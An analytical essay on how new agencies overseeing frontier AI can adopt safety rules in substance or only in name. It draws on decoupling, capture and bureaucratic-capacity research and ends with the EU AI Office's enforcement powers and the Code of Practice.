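# Regulatory capacity and substantive versus nominal compliance in new agencies overseeing frontier AI

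## What it means for a regulator to adopt a safety rule in substance or only in name

In the past few years, several governments have created offices to oversee developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Britain opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and the European Commission set up its AI Office in 2024. Much of their work relies on documents, especially safety frameworks, in which developers publicly describe how they assess and limit severe risks from their models. Suppose two offices receive the same framework from the same company. Staff at one confirm that it has all the required headings and file it. Staff at the other identify its most important claims, test the model themselves, find that a safeguard fails, and delay the release until the company fixes it.

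A safety norm is a shared or legal expectation about how to handle risk. Both offices have adopted the norm that a developer should show evidence that a model is acceptably safe before releasing it. Compliance is substantive when the norm changes what an agency or firm does and decides, including when that is difficult or expensive. It is nominal when the organisation adopts the norm on paper and carries on as before. Some scholars call this ceremonial or symbolic compliance, and the political scientist Andrew Walter, writing about East Asian banking after the 1997 financial crisis, called it mock compliance.

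### Agencies and firms

People often run together two separate matters: whether the agency takes a rule seriously, and whether the firms do. All four combinations are possible.

- Both take it seriously. Car safety comes close. The sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, observed that governments can inspect each automobile and even discredit it in law, which gives a manufacturer good reason to build cars that pass.
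- The agency does and the firm does not. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that recognised the American regulators' laboratory test and cut emissions properly only while the test ran. The company admitted it in 2015, after the regulators threatened to withhold approval from its next models.
- The firms do and the agency does not, or there is no agency. Anthropic published the first frontier safety policy in September 2023, when no law required one, and twelve companies had such policies by December 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Publishing a policy is not the same as following it. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study that found companies had fulfilled earlier voluntary commitments unevenly, which suggests they kept some promises that nobody could enforce.
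- Neither does. New York City's law on automated hiring seems to have gone this way.

That law, Local Law 144, requires employers who use automated hiring tools to publish an independent bias audit every year and to tell candidates about the tools, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. In December 2025 the State Comptroller published an audit of the city department that enforces the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the auditors called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised both the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance reviews. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the auditors looked at 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, where the department had found one. Because these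 violations are unproven, the evidence against the department is stronger than the evidence against the employers.

The right remedy depends on whether the firms or the agency are treating the rule as a formality. Better tests and larger penalties may help if firms are faking compliance and the agency is trying to enforce the rule. If the agency enforces the rule only in name, a new duty on firms will mostly produce more paperwork. An agency that never tests anything also cannot tell sincere firms from insincere ones, because both submit the same documents.

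### Why organisations adopt rules they do not follow

Most explanations still start from Meyer and Rowan, who separated an organisation's formal structure (its departments, stated goals and written policies) from what its members do each day. They argued that many formal structures spread because society regards them as proper, rather than because they coordinate work well, as earlier theorists had assumed. A safety department makes an organisation look responsible, which brings it legitimacy, funding and some protection against claims of negligence, whether or not anyone is safer. Their clearest example is No Smoking signs, which companies need "regardless of their enforcement".

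When a general rule fits an organisation's work badly, enforcing it strictly may disrupt the work or expose the poor fit, but the organisation would lose legitimacy by dropping it. Managers therefore keep the rule and let daily practice diverge from it, which is called decoupling. Because an inspector might find the gap, decoupled organisations keep inspection rare and ritualised. Outsiders such as accrediting bodies, boards of trustees and government agencies often cooperate by accepting an organisation's credentials at face value. The theory can therefore apply to a regulator in two ways. Its own staff may not practise its policies, and it may choose not to check whether companies follow theirs.

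Meyer and Rowan expected decoupling most where outputs are hard to judge, such as in schools, research units and government bureaucracies. Frontier AI safety looks like another such field. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that outside assessments of whether developers follow their own frameworks remain limited, partly because there is little public information and no standardised external audit. However, Meyer and Rowan's 1977 article offers a theory with illustrations but no new data, and it takes no position on whether decoupling does harm overall. People in a decoupled organisation may act in good faith and make things work informally.

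Nor does anyone have to intend the gap. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, drew on 359 interviews in and around 17 multinational corporations and found that firms under identical pressures decoupled in different ways and for different reasons. Where firms responded locally, without coordination from the centre, some of the decoupling was deliberate and some simply emerged. An AI office could likewise drift into filing documents without any official having chosen it. (What pushes agencies towards acting on a rule or resisting it is a large subject of its own.)

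The failures discussed so far involve not doing what a policy prescribes. In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, Bromley and Powell (2012) argued that another gap, means-ends decoupling, had become more common and more consequential. This occurs when an organisation carries out its policy faithfully but the policy does not achieve its intended result. For example, an AI office could verify that every developer had run a prescribed test for dangerous capabilities, but the test could miss the capability that mattered. Bromley and Powell expected such organisations to grow more complex internally, to reform themselves perpetually, and to divert resources from their core goals into monitoring and evaluation.

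Narrowing one of the two gaps may widen the other. *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields* (Wijen, 2014) considers fields where observers struggle to see what firms do, trace causes and measure results. Firms that are hard to observe can more easily fake compliance, so rule-makers respond with concrete, uniform rules and strong incentives. But where causes are tangled and practices vary, uniform rules fit many cases badly and leave firms little room to use judgement, so enforcing them to the letter can make the goal harder to reach. Wijen's example is voluntary sustainability standards, such as labels for timber and fish. Some studies find that certification improves social or environmental outcomes, while others find a modest effect, no effect or a negative relationship. These mixed findings are compatible with Wijen's trade-off but don't establish it, because weak enforcement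 could produce much the same pattern.

Haack and Schoeneborn (2014), in *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?*, objected to extending the term "decoupling" to policies that do not work. They argued that such a failure is a technical problem of effectiveness, whereas classic decoupling is about how organisations keep their legitimacy, and that using one word for both blurs the concept. They also thought Wijen's picture too static because, in their view, nominal compliance sometimes leads to substantive compliance. A company that publicly promises to close the gap between its policy and its conduct gives critics a commitment to hold it to, and may end up "morally entrapped" into doing what it first only said.

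For judging a regulator, the dispute over the label matters less than the different evidence the two gaps require. An agency can sincerely follow a rule that does not make anyone safer, so whether it practises its policy and whether the policy works have to be checked separately. A patient outsider can usually find some evidence of the first in the agency's conduct. The second has to be judged from outcomes, and for severe but rare harms there may be none for years.

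### Copying the look of a working agency

Development economists use the term isomorphic mimicry for a version of this problem in governments, where a state body copies the outward form of a successful organisation elsewhere without acquiring its function. *Looking like a state*, by Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock, defines it briefly as "looks like" substituting for "does". An earlier paper of the same title by the same three (Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews, 2012) gives the example of the Solomon Islands, where an international mission built a state-of-the-art courthouse and a jail after violent unrest in the early 2000s. Each cost millions of dollars, but the courthouse was used only twice in its first year, while a backlog of 800 cases kept growing. Mozambique's financial management is a less extreme example. It averaged a B on indicators of changes in law and form, and a C on indicators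 of what officials did with them.

Pritchett and colleagues explain this through incentives. A public body can earn legitimacy by getting results or by resembling bodies that get results elsewhere. If the people who fund and judge it reward resemblance, it makes sense for the body to imitate and for its staff to follow procedure. Funders often make things worse by giving a young organisation more tasks than it can handle, which Pritchett and colleagues call premature load bearing. Their cases involve poor countries and foreign donors, and wealthy states setting up AI offices start with far more administrative capability. But the incentive also exists in wealthy states, because a government can announce an AI institute much sooner than it can show that the institute has made anything safer.

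The charge of merely mimicking a regulator is easy to overuse, because it applies only to bodies that were meant to regulate. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found only six provisions in binding law, two of which set up evaluation institutions without requiring any evaluations. The study cautions against reading this pattern as a failed attempt to govern the models, and observes that governments created these institutes to measure and advise.

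### The parts of regulatory capacity

An agency may also fail because it lacks regulatory capacity, which consists of legal powers, staff, money, expertise, access to information, and the freedom to use them. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) scores countries on similar criteria, including whether they have a dedicated oversight body, its independence and legal authority, its resources and expertise, and its coordination with other agencies. Because the scores depend on what a policy provides for, a country could in principle score very well even if its oversight body had never opened a case.

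Money and headcount are the easiest things to count, but they can reveal little about how well an organisation performs. In 1996 researchers visiting rural schools in selected Indian states found 48 percent of teachers absent. From 2001 a national programme expanded school budgets, hiring and teacher training. When the researchers returned in 2008, enrolment was up and many buildings were better, but the absence rate, on preliminary figures, was still 48 percent. Pritchett and colleagues present this as a failure of implementation. They argue that training and extra money are attractive responses to such failures because both seem obvious and the same policies work in other countries, but that results depend mainly on the wider system around an organisation and on what that system rewards.

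Total headcount is also a poor guide to whether the EU AI Office could check a developer's claims about AI agents, because it doesn't show what staff work on. The office spreads its staff over six units, including one called "AI for Societal Good", and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) places the enforcement of rules on agents within just two of them. By comparison, METR, which evaluates AI models for a narrow set of risks, has 30 staff for that work alone.

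*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites a severe shortage of AI specialists in the US federal government, which struggles to match private pay. AI firms are glad to provide the missing expertise, but their own interests influence what they offer. An agency that learns everything from the companies it oversees risks capture, meaning that it may steer regulation toward the industry's interests and away from the public's.

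Legal powers are no better as a single measure. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026), a survey of laws on misinformation, concludes that formal powers alone do not indicate enforcement capacity, and proposes also recording caseloads and published enforcement outcomes. Conversely, Britain's institute built testing tools that anyone can use, but tools without authority to act on the findings give only partial protection, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026). An agency's freedom depends heavily on political insulation, the legal and financial arrangements that make it hard for elected officials to direct the agency or withhold its funding. These parts do not substitute for one another very well. Ample staff, for example, cannot make up for having no right to see the documents.

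### Six signs that an agency means it

Outsiders can rarely watch an agency make decisions, so they have to judge it by what they can see. Six signs are useful, but none is conclusive, and an agency that only wanted to look serious could produce most of them individually.

1. The agency uses its powers without waiting for a scandal. It tests models and sends requests for information (formal demands for documents or answers) before anything has gone wrong. But a new office may send requests to be seen sending them and never study the replies. An apparently idle office may be settling problems with firms in private.

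2. Its staff check what documents contain as well as whether they exist. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded frameworks on 65 criteria and found discretionary language and missing inputs to risk management. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) separated what that framework claims from what it commits the company to, and objected that it allows the chief executive to override safety recommendations. A check for presence alone would pass all of these documents. Reading them is no guarantee either, as New York City's inaccurate compliance reviews show, and staff may read diligently against a checklist that asks the wrong questions.

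3. Its decisions change what firms do. A company postpones a release, adds a safeguard or withdraws a product. The difficulty is knowing what would have happened otherwise, since the company may have planned the change already and be happy to let the regulator take credit. Deterrence creates the opposite error: if firms fix problems because they expect an inspection, the agency's record will look empty.

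4. Staff time goes to the task. This is better evidence than the size of the payroll, because it shows what managers give up other work for. Hours can still disappear into elaborate procedure, which is what Bromley and Powell expected where nobody can see whether the means serve the end. A small team that borrows outside experts may look negligent on this measure and be nothing of the kind.

5. The agency gives public reasons for what it decides, including decisions to do nothing. Reasons let others check the reasoning and, if Haack and Schoeneborn are right about public promises, may bind the agency later. They can also be ceremonial, written afterwards to make a decision look prudent. Some good reasons have to stay secret, for example when they would reveal how to defeat a safeguard. Comparisons between countries carry an extra hazard: *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* warns that visible enforcement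 may cluster where governments are better at reporting it.

6. It acts against a target that is costly to confront, such as the largest developer or one on which the government itself relies. The legal scholar Jonas Schuett, whose work *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* discusses, has argued that the high cost of pausing development gives companies strong incentives to comply superficially, so the expensive cases are where an agency's resolve matters most. Size alone is a poor guide to cost, however. A very large company that has fallen out with the government may be a cheap target, and a record fine may be small beside its revenue and leave its conduct alone. An agency may also have no such case to show because its largest firms are complying.

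## What makes an agency act on a new rule or resist it

Officials who receive a new safety rule can enforce it, set it aside, or quietly work against it. Scholars have explained this choice by what the agency can do, what its staff gain from becoming experts, who designed the agency, how close it is to the industry, and what its staff were doing before they received the rule. These explanations overlap, and a few contradict each other. Firms then choose how to respond, based partly on what they expect the agency to do.

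### Weak agencies are harder to steer

When agencies lack competence, laws become "merely expressions of intent", according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Competent Bureaucracy* (2026). The political scientists John Huber and Nolan McCarty made a less obvious claim in *Bureaucratic capacity, delegation, and political reform* (2004): officials in a weak agency also have less reason to try to obey the law. In a companion chapter, Huber and McCarty's *Bureaucratic Capacity and Legislative Performance*, they set out the mechanism in full. It works like this:

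1. A legislature passes a law that sets a permitted range for some policy, such as how strictly an agency inspects.
2. A senior official has their own view of the right strictness, and picks a level to aim for.
3. The agency misses the target by a random error of up to Ω in either direction. A large Ω means low capacity, whether because subordinates ignore instructions, take bribes or don't know how to do the job.
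4. Politicians see the result but not what the official was aiming for. If the result falls outside the permitted range, they catch it with probability γ and impose a penalty δ. They may therefore punish someone who tried to comply and missed, and let off someone who never tried but got lucky.

Suppose the law caps something at 50 and an agency official would prefer a higher figure. If the agency never misses its target by more than 2, the official can guarantee a legal result by aiming at 48. If it can miss by 20, the official has to aim at 30, which may be far from what they want, and many officials would rather accept some risk of exceeding the cap. When results vary that much, aiming slightly closer to the preferred figure also barely changes the risk of a penalty, so the threat of one deters much less.

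When the expected penalty is fairly small, the furthest that any law can move the official's target from their own preference is

γδ / (2sΩ)

where s is the chance that the agency's result stands, without the legislature or the president getting their way by other means, such as a court ruling or an executive order. If the maximum error doubles, this distance halves. Doubling the penalty would restore it, but politicians would then be punishing officials more heavily for what are increasingly accidents.

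Huber and McCarty call this loss of control the compliance effect, and distinguish it from the efficiency effect, which is the damage botched work does to a policy's value. If a legislature is only amending an existing programme, botched work harms the old and new versions equally, but the compliance effect remains. They expect politicians to respond by giving weak agencies more latitude or by not legislating at all. In their 2004 article, they add that politicians with a weak bureaucracy may get stuck with it because they have little incentive to reform it.

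The evidence is only suggestive. In the decade before the Civil Service Reform Act of 1883, which began to replace political patronage with hiring on merit, the US Congress made an average of 240 changes to the federal code per two-year term. By 1920 the merit system covered 80 percent of the federal workforce, and the average had risen above 1,300. Huber and McCarty say this does not establish a causal link, and much else changed in America over those years. Their model also assumes that politicians and officials know equally well which policies would work. This is strange for a technical field, where a legislature creates an agency largely because it needs people who know more than it does.

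### Why officials become experts

Gailmard and Patty (2007), in *Slackers and Zealots*, asked why anyone in government would bother to acquire expertise. Much of what makes an official good at the job, such as knowing the agency's records, procedures and policy details, is worth little elsewhere. Learning it takes effort, and the private sector will pay more later on. An official who learns it may then lose the job or have to use the knowledge for policies they dislike.

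The model has two types of official. Zealots care about policy, while slackers care only about material rewards. The legislature cannot tell them apart and cannot pay bonuses for expertise, but it can offer discretion, which is room to depart from the policy it would have chosen itself. The game has two periods. In the first, the official decides whether to become an expert, makes policy within the limits of that discretion, and then decides whether to stay. Those who want to stay keep their jobs with probability p, which represents job security. The legislature then sets a new level of discretion, knowing whether the official has become an expert.

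Slackers never invest in expertise, because it does not raise their pay, and they leave for better-paid work. Zealots invest if their future control over policy is worth more to them than the effort and the lost income. Gailmard and Patty write that "discretion is a substitute for money, but only for zealots". Zealots need job security as well as discretion, because a secure job without influence gives them no reason to invest, and influence is worth little to them if they may be gone before they can use it. The higher p is, the more effort and lost income a zealot will accept to become an expert.

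Gailmard and Patty's model has only two kinds of stable outcome. In the first, which they compare to a "regime of clerkship", officials have no discretion, learn little and all leave. In the second, "politicized competence", zealots become experts and bend policy somewhat towards their own views. The neutral expert described in civil service textbooks never appears, because a neutral official would have no reason to learn. A legislature that wants expert regulators therefore has to accept that policy will drift somewhat from its wishes. It may reasonably refuse if the subject is simple or the officials' views are extreme.

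As zealots become more common, each has less incentive to stay, because a zealot who leaves can expect another to do the work. Uncertainty about a policy's effects gives them more incentive to stay, because nobody would gain from expertise if everyone could predict those effects. The argument should therefore apply especially to frontier AI, where the effects of policy are hard to predict.

But the premise that expertise has little value elsewhere looks weak for an AI office, because a person who learns to test models for dangerous capabilities can take that skill to a developer. Gailmard and Patty reply that their results need only part of the expertise to be specific to the agency. But they also assume that learning does not raise outside pay so much that slackers start to invest in expertise too. If it does, the office may train people who soon leave. Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016)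 found, in a related model, that agencies with expertise that private employers will pay for need quite different pay and promotion rules from other agencies.

Job security may not be strictly necessary either. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Personnel Is Policy* gives the example of Uhler, a specialist who ran the US Steamboat Inspection Service while politicians were packing the Post Office with loyalists. No politician had a say in the appointment. This shows that experts could rise under patronage, though a single appointment is little evidence of how often they did.

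### Agencies designed by their opponents

Huber and McCarty concluded that politicians should always prefer capable officials, even ones who disagree with them. The political scientist Terry Moe had argued nearly the opposite in a 1989 chapter. According to graduate students' notes on the chapter (Wikisum's *Moe*), he held that "American public bureaucracy is not designed to be effective", because the groups that fight over an agency's creation also fight over its structure.

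The losers in that fight usually have enough power to demand concessions. They ask for procedures that let them submit evidence, appeal and delay, for formal assessments to justify each decision, and for appointment rules that let politicians direct the agency. The winners also hamper the agency. Since they may lose the next election, they protect it from future enemies with rigid mandates and court-like procedures that they would never choose on technical grounds. Presidents then add another layer of control. In one of Moe's examples, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, unions burdened the agency with awkward devices to force it to act, and business secured fragmented arrangements around it.

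Dividing work among separate bureaucracies can weaken a rule even when nobody intends it to. Carcelli argues in *Bureaucratic Structure and Compliance with International Agreements* that this division shields some officials from pressure to comply. Carcelli examines this with data on a 2001 agreement among wealthy countries to reduce "tied" aid, which recipients must spend on the donor's goods.

Politicians can also weaken an agency through its staff. Sisak and Swank (2026), in *Trust and Policy Capacity*, model politicians who choose officials with the next election in mind. In a polarised society, politicians who are sceptical of a policy and want less done may deliberately appoint less capable people, so that future governments will have less reason to trust and carry out what the agency designs. This directly challenges Huber and McCarty's conclusion, which comes from a model in which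 politicians want to get something done.

If Moe is right, an agency that looks reluctant may be slow because somebody designed it to be slow, in which case training its staff will not help much. But the features that slow an agency can also have innocent explanations. A right of appeal, for example, delays sound decisions but also protects firms from arbitrary ones, so we cannot tell from its presence why anyone asked for it. Moe's cases are also all American. Parliamentary governments face fewer veto points, so they may compromise less over an agency's design.

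Agencies also do not always remain as weak as their opponents made them. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter studied why the US Post Office and Department of Agriculture came to make policy independently in the Progressive Era, a period of reform around the start of the twentieth century, while the Interior Department did not. He attributed the difference to reputation. Mid-level officials in the first two departments convinced varied groups that they provided a useful service that nobody else could, which made it politically risky for politicians to ignore them. Legal Planet's *Is Bureaucratic Leadership an Oxymoron* (2012) lists some of the results, including the parcel post and the Food and Drug Act, which bureau chiefs often achieved despite indifference or opposition in Congress. Carpenter and Krause (2012), in *Reputation and Public Administration*, define an organisation's reputation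 as a set of beliefs about its capacities, intentions, history and mission, held by many audiences.

Carpenter agrees with Huber and McCarty that competence brings an agency more authority, but they disagree about who ends up in charge. Carpenter argues that a competent agency acquires room to act without explicit approval, while Huber and McCarty argue that politicians give a competent agency more work because they can control it better. Both accounts could be true, of different agencies or of the same agency at different ages.

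Autonomy also has drawbacks. *Reputation-Sourced Authority* argues that a strong reputation makes an agency harder to oversee, because the audiences that admire it will resist attempts to check it. Concern for reputation can also make officials timid. The Cicero Institute's *Squawking & Capture* describes the economist Clare Leaver's "minimal squawk" hypothesis, that officials who worry about their careers may distort decisions to avoid public criticism. A firm that complains loudly might then get lenient treatment from officials even if it has never befriended or paid them.

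### Capture

To an outsider, that leniency would look like capture. Capture theory has two classic versions. In *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955), the political scientist Marver Bernstein wrote that regulators pass through a life cycle of gestation, youth, maturity and old age. A public campaign leads to a new commission, which begins aggressively. The public then loses interest, the commission settles into routine, and in old age it mainly protects the industry. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation themselves because it can keep out competitors. A few firms with a lot at stake can organise far more easily than millions of consumers who each lose a little.

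An 1892 letter by Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, helped to inspire Bernstein. Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railroads. He wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision, while that supervision was "almost entirely nominal", and that it would side more with the railroads as it aged. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, point out that this was a prediction by an interested party. It does not show that the commission did what Olney expected.

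Carpenter and Moss have a similar complaint about much of the research since then. Stigler proposed to infer a regulation's purpose from who gained by it, but nearly every regulation benefits somebody, so finding winners does not establish its purpose. For example, once large firms had complied with an American workplace standard for cotton dust, they stopped asking for changes to it. The economist W. Kip Viscusi inferred that they now valued the standard as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia or broad public support could also explain the standard's stability.

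To establish capture, they want a researcher to state what the public interest requires in a form that others could refute, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry, and show that the industry intended this shift and did enough to have plausibly caused part of it. They also distinguish weak capture, where industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation but the public is still better off than with no regulation, from strong capture, where the public would be better off without the regulation or with a complete replacement. The case studies in their book found limited capture in a range of mostly American agencies.

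Their test requires proof of intent, which is difficult to establish. It is probably too strict for some purposes, and they accept that it may miss real cases. If officials gradually adopt the industry's outlook because they talk to nobody else, and no firm planned this, the agency would pass the test but serve the public no better than one that failed.

The most common suspicion is about the revolving door, the movement of staff between regulators and regulated firms. Makkai and Braithwaite (1992), in *In and Out of the Revolving Door*, tested this suspicion among Australian nursing home inspectors and found three attitudes that people group together as capture: identifying with the industry, sympathising with homes' problems in meeting standards, and not being tough. Inspectors who had been senior managers in the industry tended to be less tough in their attitudes. The other two attitudes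 were associated with hoping to get an industry job later, but not with having held one before.

However, neither these attitudes nor the inspectors' career histories explained much of how toughly they enforced the rules. Makkai and Braithwaite concluded that capture depends mostly on the situation, and that restricting appointments from or to the industry is a flawed policy. They also found that tougher inspectors were more likely to leave the agency over time. An agency could therefore soften through turnover alone, without anyone changing their mind. Nursing home inspection is very different from testing AI models, and a single firm's job offer may matter more where a handful of developers employ most of the specialists.

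### Resistance from within

In *Bureaucracy* (1989), the political scientist James Q. Wilson argued that an agency free of industry influence may still resist a rule because it does not fit the agency's work. Official goals are often too vague to guide daily work, so staff rely on the situations they face, their previous jobs, their professional training and their colleagues' expectations. They carry out new duties that fit these habits, but tend to give less time and talent to those that don't. At the US Federal Trade Commission, for example, lawyers tended to favour clear violations that they could take to trial, while economists preferred cases with a large effect on competition. If an AI office recruits mainly from inspectorates that check product files, its staff may well treat a safety framework as another file to check.

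In *Working, Shirking, and Sabotage* (1997), John Brehm and Scott Gates distinguish between officials who put effort into a policy (working), those who hold effort back out of laziness or disagreement (shirking), and those who put effort into making it fail (sabotage). Using surveys of American public employees and observations of police officers, Brehm and Gates found that most officials work, and that their own values and their colleagues explain this better than supervision does. That suggests politicians influence an agency more through recruitment than through monitoring. But most of these officials were doing a job they had chosen, and they may be less willing to cooperate with a rule that changes it.

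Resisting a rule sometimes serves its purpose. Suppose a law requires an office to clear any model that passes a particular safety test, and developers then train their models on the test questions. Staff who refuse to accept a pass as evidence of safety are breaking the rule, but they are doing what the legislature wanted. Legislatures give experts discretion for cases like this.

Officials who dislike a rule for worse reasons will also describe their objection as expert judgement. Sound objections can usually be put in writing, with a better way to reach the same end, and they don't change with the firm under review. Foot-dragging leaves fewer records. Open dissent also lets the legislature decide whether to amend its rule, as it should. Dissenting openly may even be in the officials' interest. In a formal model, Gailmard (2001), *Expertise, Subversion, and Bureaucratic Discretion*, found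 that officials would want laws to be difficult to subvert, because the possibility of subversion affects the discretion they receive.

### What a firm stands to lose

So far the argument has been about agencies. A firm deciding whether to follow a rule has a simpler sum to do, at least if it cares only about money:

expected penalty = chance of a check × chance that the check detects the violation × chance that detection leads to a sanction × fine

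In an illustrative example with invented numbers, a firm with an annual turnover of €40 billion faces a fine of 3 percent, or €1.2 billion. The chance of a check is 0.5, the chance of detection is 0.3 and the chance of a sanction is 0.2. Their product is 0.03, so the expected penalty is €36 million.

Now suppose that skipping a required evaluation would let the firm release a model a week earlier, and that each week is worth €50 million in profit. The firm gains by skipping it. If the agency doubles its chance of detecting the violation to 0.6, the expected penalty rises to €72 million, and the firm does better to comply. But if the evaluation takes four weeks, skipping it is worth €200 million, far more than the expected penalty even at the higher chance of detection.

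| Scenario | Check | Detection | Sanction | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | €36 million |
| Detection doubled | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | €72 million |
| Perfect detection | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.2 | €120 million |
| Perfect detection, sanctions doubled | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.4 | €240 million |

An agency that detected every violation it checked for would still fail to deter the four-week breach if it punished only one in five. Expertise mostly affects detection, while political pressure, capture and timidity mostly affect whether the agency punishes the violations it finds. An agency that is strong at detection but weak at punishment, or the reverse, may achieve very little.

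The formula leaves out a lot. Regulators often fine less than the maximum. A firm may also fear lawsuits, lost customers or an order to withdraw the model, and many managers obey the law without making any such calculation. A firm also has to estimate the probabilities in the formula from what the agency has done before, so a new agency's first few cases probably have an outsized effect. Firms can change these probabilities too. If inspectors check only whether a document exists, a firm can reduce its risk of detection to almost nothing by writing one.

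### Mandates, paperwork and inspection

Shi and Connelly (2018), in *Is regulatory adoption ceremonial*, studied what happens when a rule makes reluctant firms appoint a lead director, an independent board member who can act as a counterweight to the chief executive. The New York Stock Exchange required this of its listed companies and NASDAQ did not, so the researchers could compare compelled adopters with voluntary ones. They found that firms on the New York exchange were more likely to have appointed a lead director as a symbolic gesture, and that their lead directors were less effective. Long-term institutional investors recognized the symbolic appointments and tended to sell, while short-term investors were misled.

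Companies choose where to list, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The mandate may still have been useful, since more companies adopt a practice when they have to, and some of the compelled appointments may have done some good. But a regulator that counted lead directors would have overestimated what its rule achieved. The long-term investors' reaction is more encouraging, because it suggests that attentive outsiders can tell the difference.

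Leaving firms to write their own rules has a similar weakness. *Setting Your Own Standards* examined companies facing a demanding governance code that a government sponsored but did not require. Many could not meet all of it, so they wrote internal codes, which could shift attention from their failure to meet the original code to their compliance with their own. The internal codes were more ceremonial at companies that depended less on stakeholders who valued good governance. Frontier AI developers also write their own safety frameworks and could use them in the same way.

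*De- and Recoupling and Public Regulation* (de Bree and Stoopendaal, 2018) examines whether a public inspector can find such gaps and get firms to close them. In 2011 the Dutch healthcare inspectorate, which had previously concentrated on indicators of quality and safety, began a trial in which inspectors examined how an organisation ensured its own compliance. Six organisations volunteered: two general hospitals, two mental health providers, one provider of care for the elderly and one for disabled people. Inspectors spent a day at each, asked managers how they knew they were in control, compared the answers given at different levels, and scored the management system on a four-level scale. The researchers watched the inspections and returned over the following year to interview managers and see what had changed.

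The inspectors found three kinds of gap. Some organisations had goals but no adequate system for reaching them. The provider of care for disabled people, for instance, had not yet included sexual abuse in its risk detection. Others had a system but did not know whether staff used it. One hospital had about 1,100 protocols and no routine check that nurses could find them. In other cases staff worked hard, but the link between their work and results was unclear. A mental health provider with an excellent record of keeping patients out of isolation had investigated only 15 of its many reported incidents and was struggling to find patterns in its suicides.

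All six organisations improved their management systems afterwards. The provider of care for the elderly had its departments score their own risks from 1 to 5 and discuss the differences, although some of its staff at first assumed that the inspectors wanted more boxes ticked. The study is good evidence that a skilled inspector can find decoupling in a day's visit, but much weaker evidence that inspection corrects it. There was no comparison group, the researchers had helped to run the trial, and they did not measure whether patients became safer. The organisations were also volunteers with a reputation for learning fast, and the inspectors used no formal enforcement. A developer that had skipped a test to release a model early would have far more reason than these organisations to hide the problem.

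## The EU AI Office and its first use of enforcement powers

Since 2 August 2026, a developer that misleads the EU AI Office has risked a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. The Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 11* explains that the EU's AI Act gives the Commission exclusive power to supervise general-purpose AI models, and that the Commission entrusts this work to the Office. The Office has little protection from political pressure, because the Commission decides on the fines and also conducts trade negotiations with the United States, where most of the leading developers have their headquarters.

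### What the Office can demand

All providers of general-purpose models have to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used for training, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Providers have further duties if their models may pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm such as a biological attack or loss of control over the model. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026) says these providers must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, track and report serious incidents, and maintain cybersecurity. The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

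These duties began to apply in August 2025, but for a year the Office could only ask companies to cooperate. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three powers it has now gained, each more intrusive than the last:

- Under Article 91, the Office can require a company to hand over documents and answer questions. Mondaq adds that each request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of possible fines.
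- Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and the company has to provide access, including to source code. The Office can do this when a company's documents are insufficient, or when its panel of scientific advisers issues a formal alert about a systemic risk.
- Under Article 93, it can require a company to meet its duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the company offers commitments that deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and declare that it sees no need for further action.

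Binding commitments could settle a case in months, without a long dispute over whether the company broke the law. But Christoph warns that if the Office accepts vague assurances from the first companies, others will conclude that it wants to avoid confrontation.

Article 101 sets one maximum fine for model providers, which is 3 percent of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In the consolidated text, which the European Commission's *Article 101* reproduces, this maximum applies to breaking the rules, ignoring a request or denying access to a model. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1 percent or €7.5 million for the last two, but those figures come from Article 99(5), which Mondaq describes as applying to providers of AI systems that give authorities wrong information.

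The correction matters because if the maximum fine for withholding documents were only a third of the maximum for the breach they would reveal, a company with a serious breach to hide might do best to withhold them. A single maximum removes that advantage, at least on paper, although actual fines depend on how serious each infringement is. Christoph estimates that 3 percent would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

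The Commission can fine a company only if it acted intentionally or negligently, and must first share its preliminary findings and hear the company's reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Office's inspection powers also have a gap. According to Mondaq, the Office can visit premises and interview people, but only in its separate work on AI systems, such as chatbots that a developer builds on its own model. When it supervises the models themselves, it relies on documents, written answers and access to the model.

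### The Code of Practice

Companies can show that they meet their duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign.

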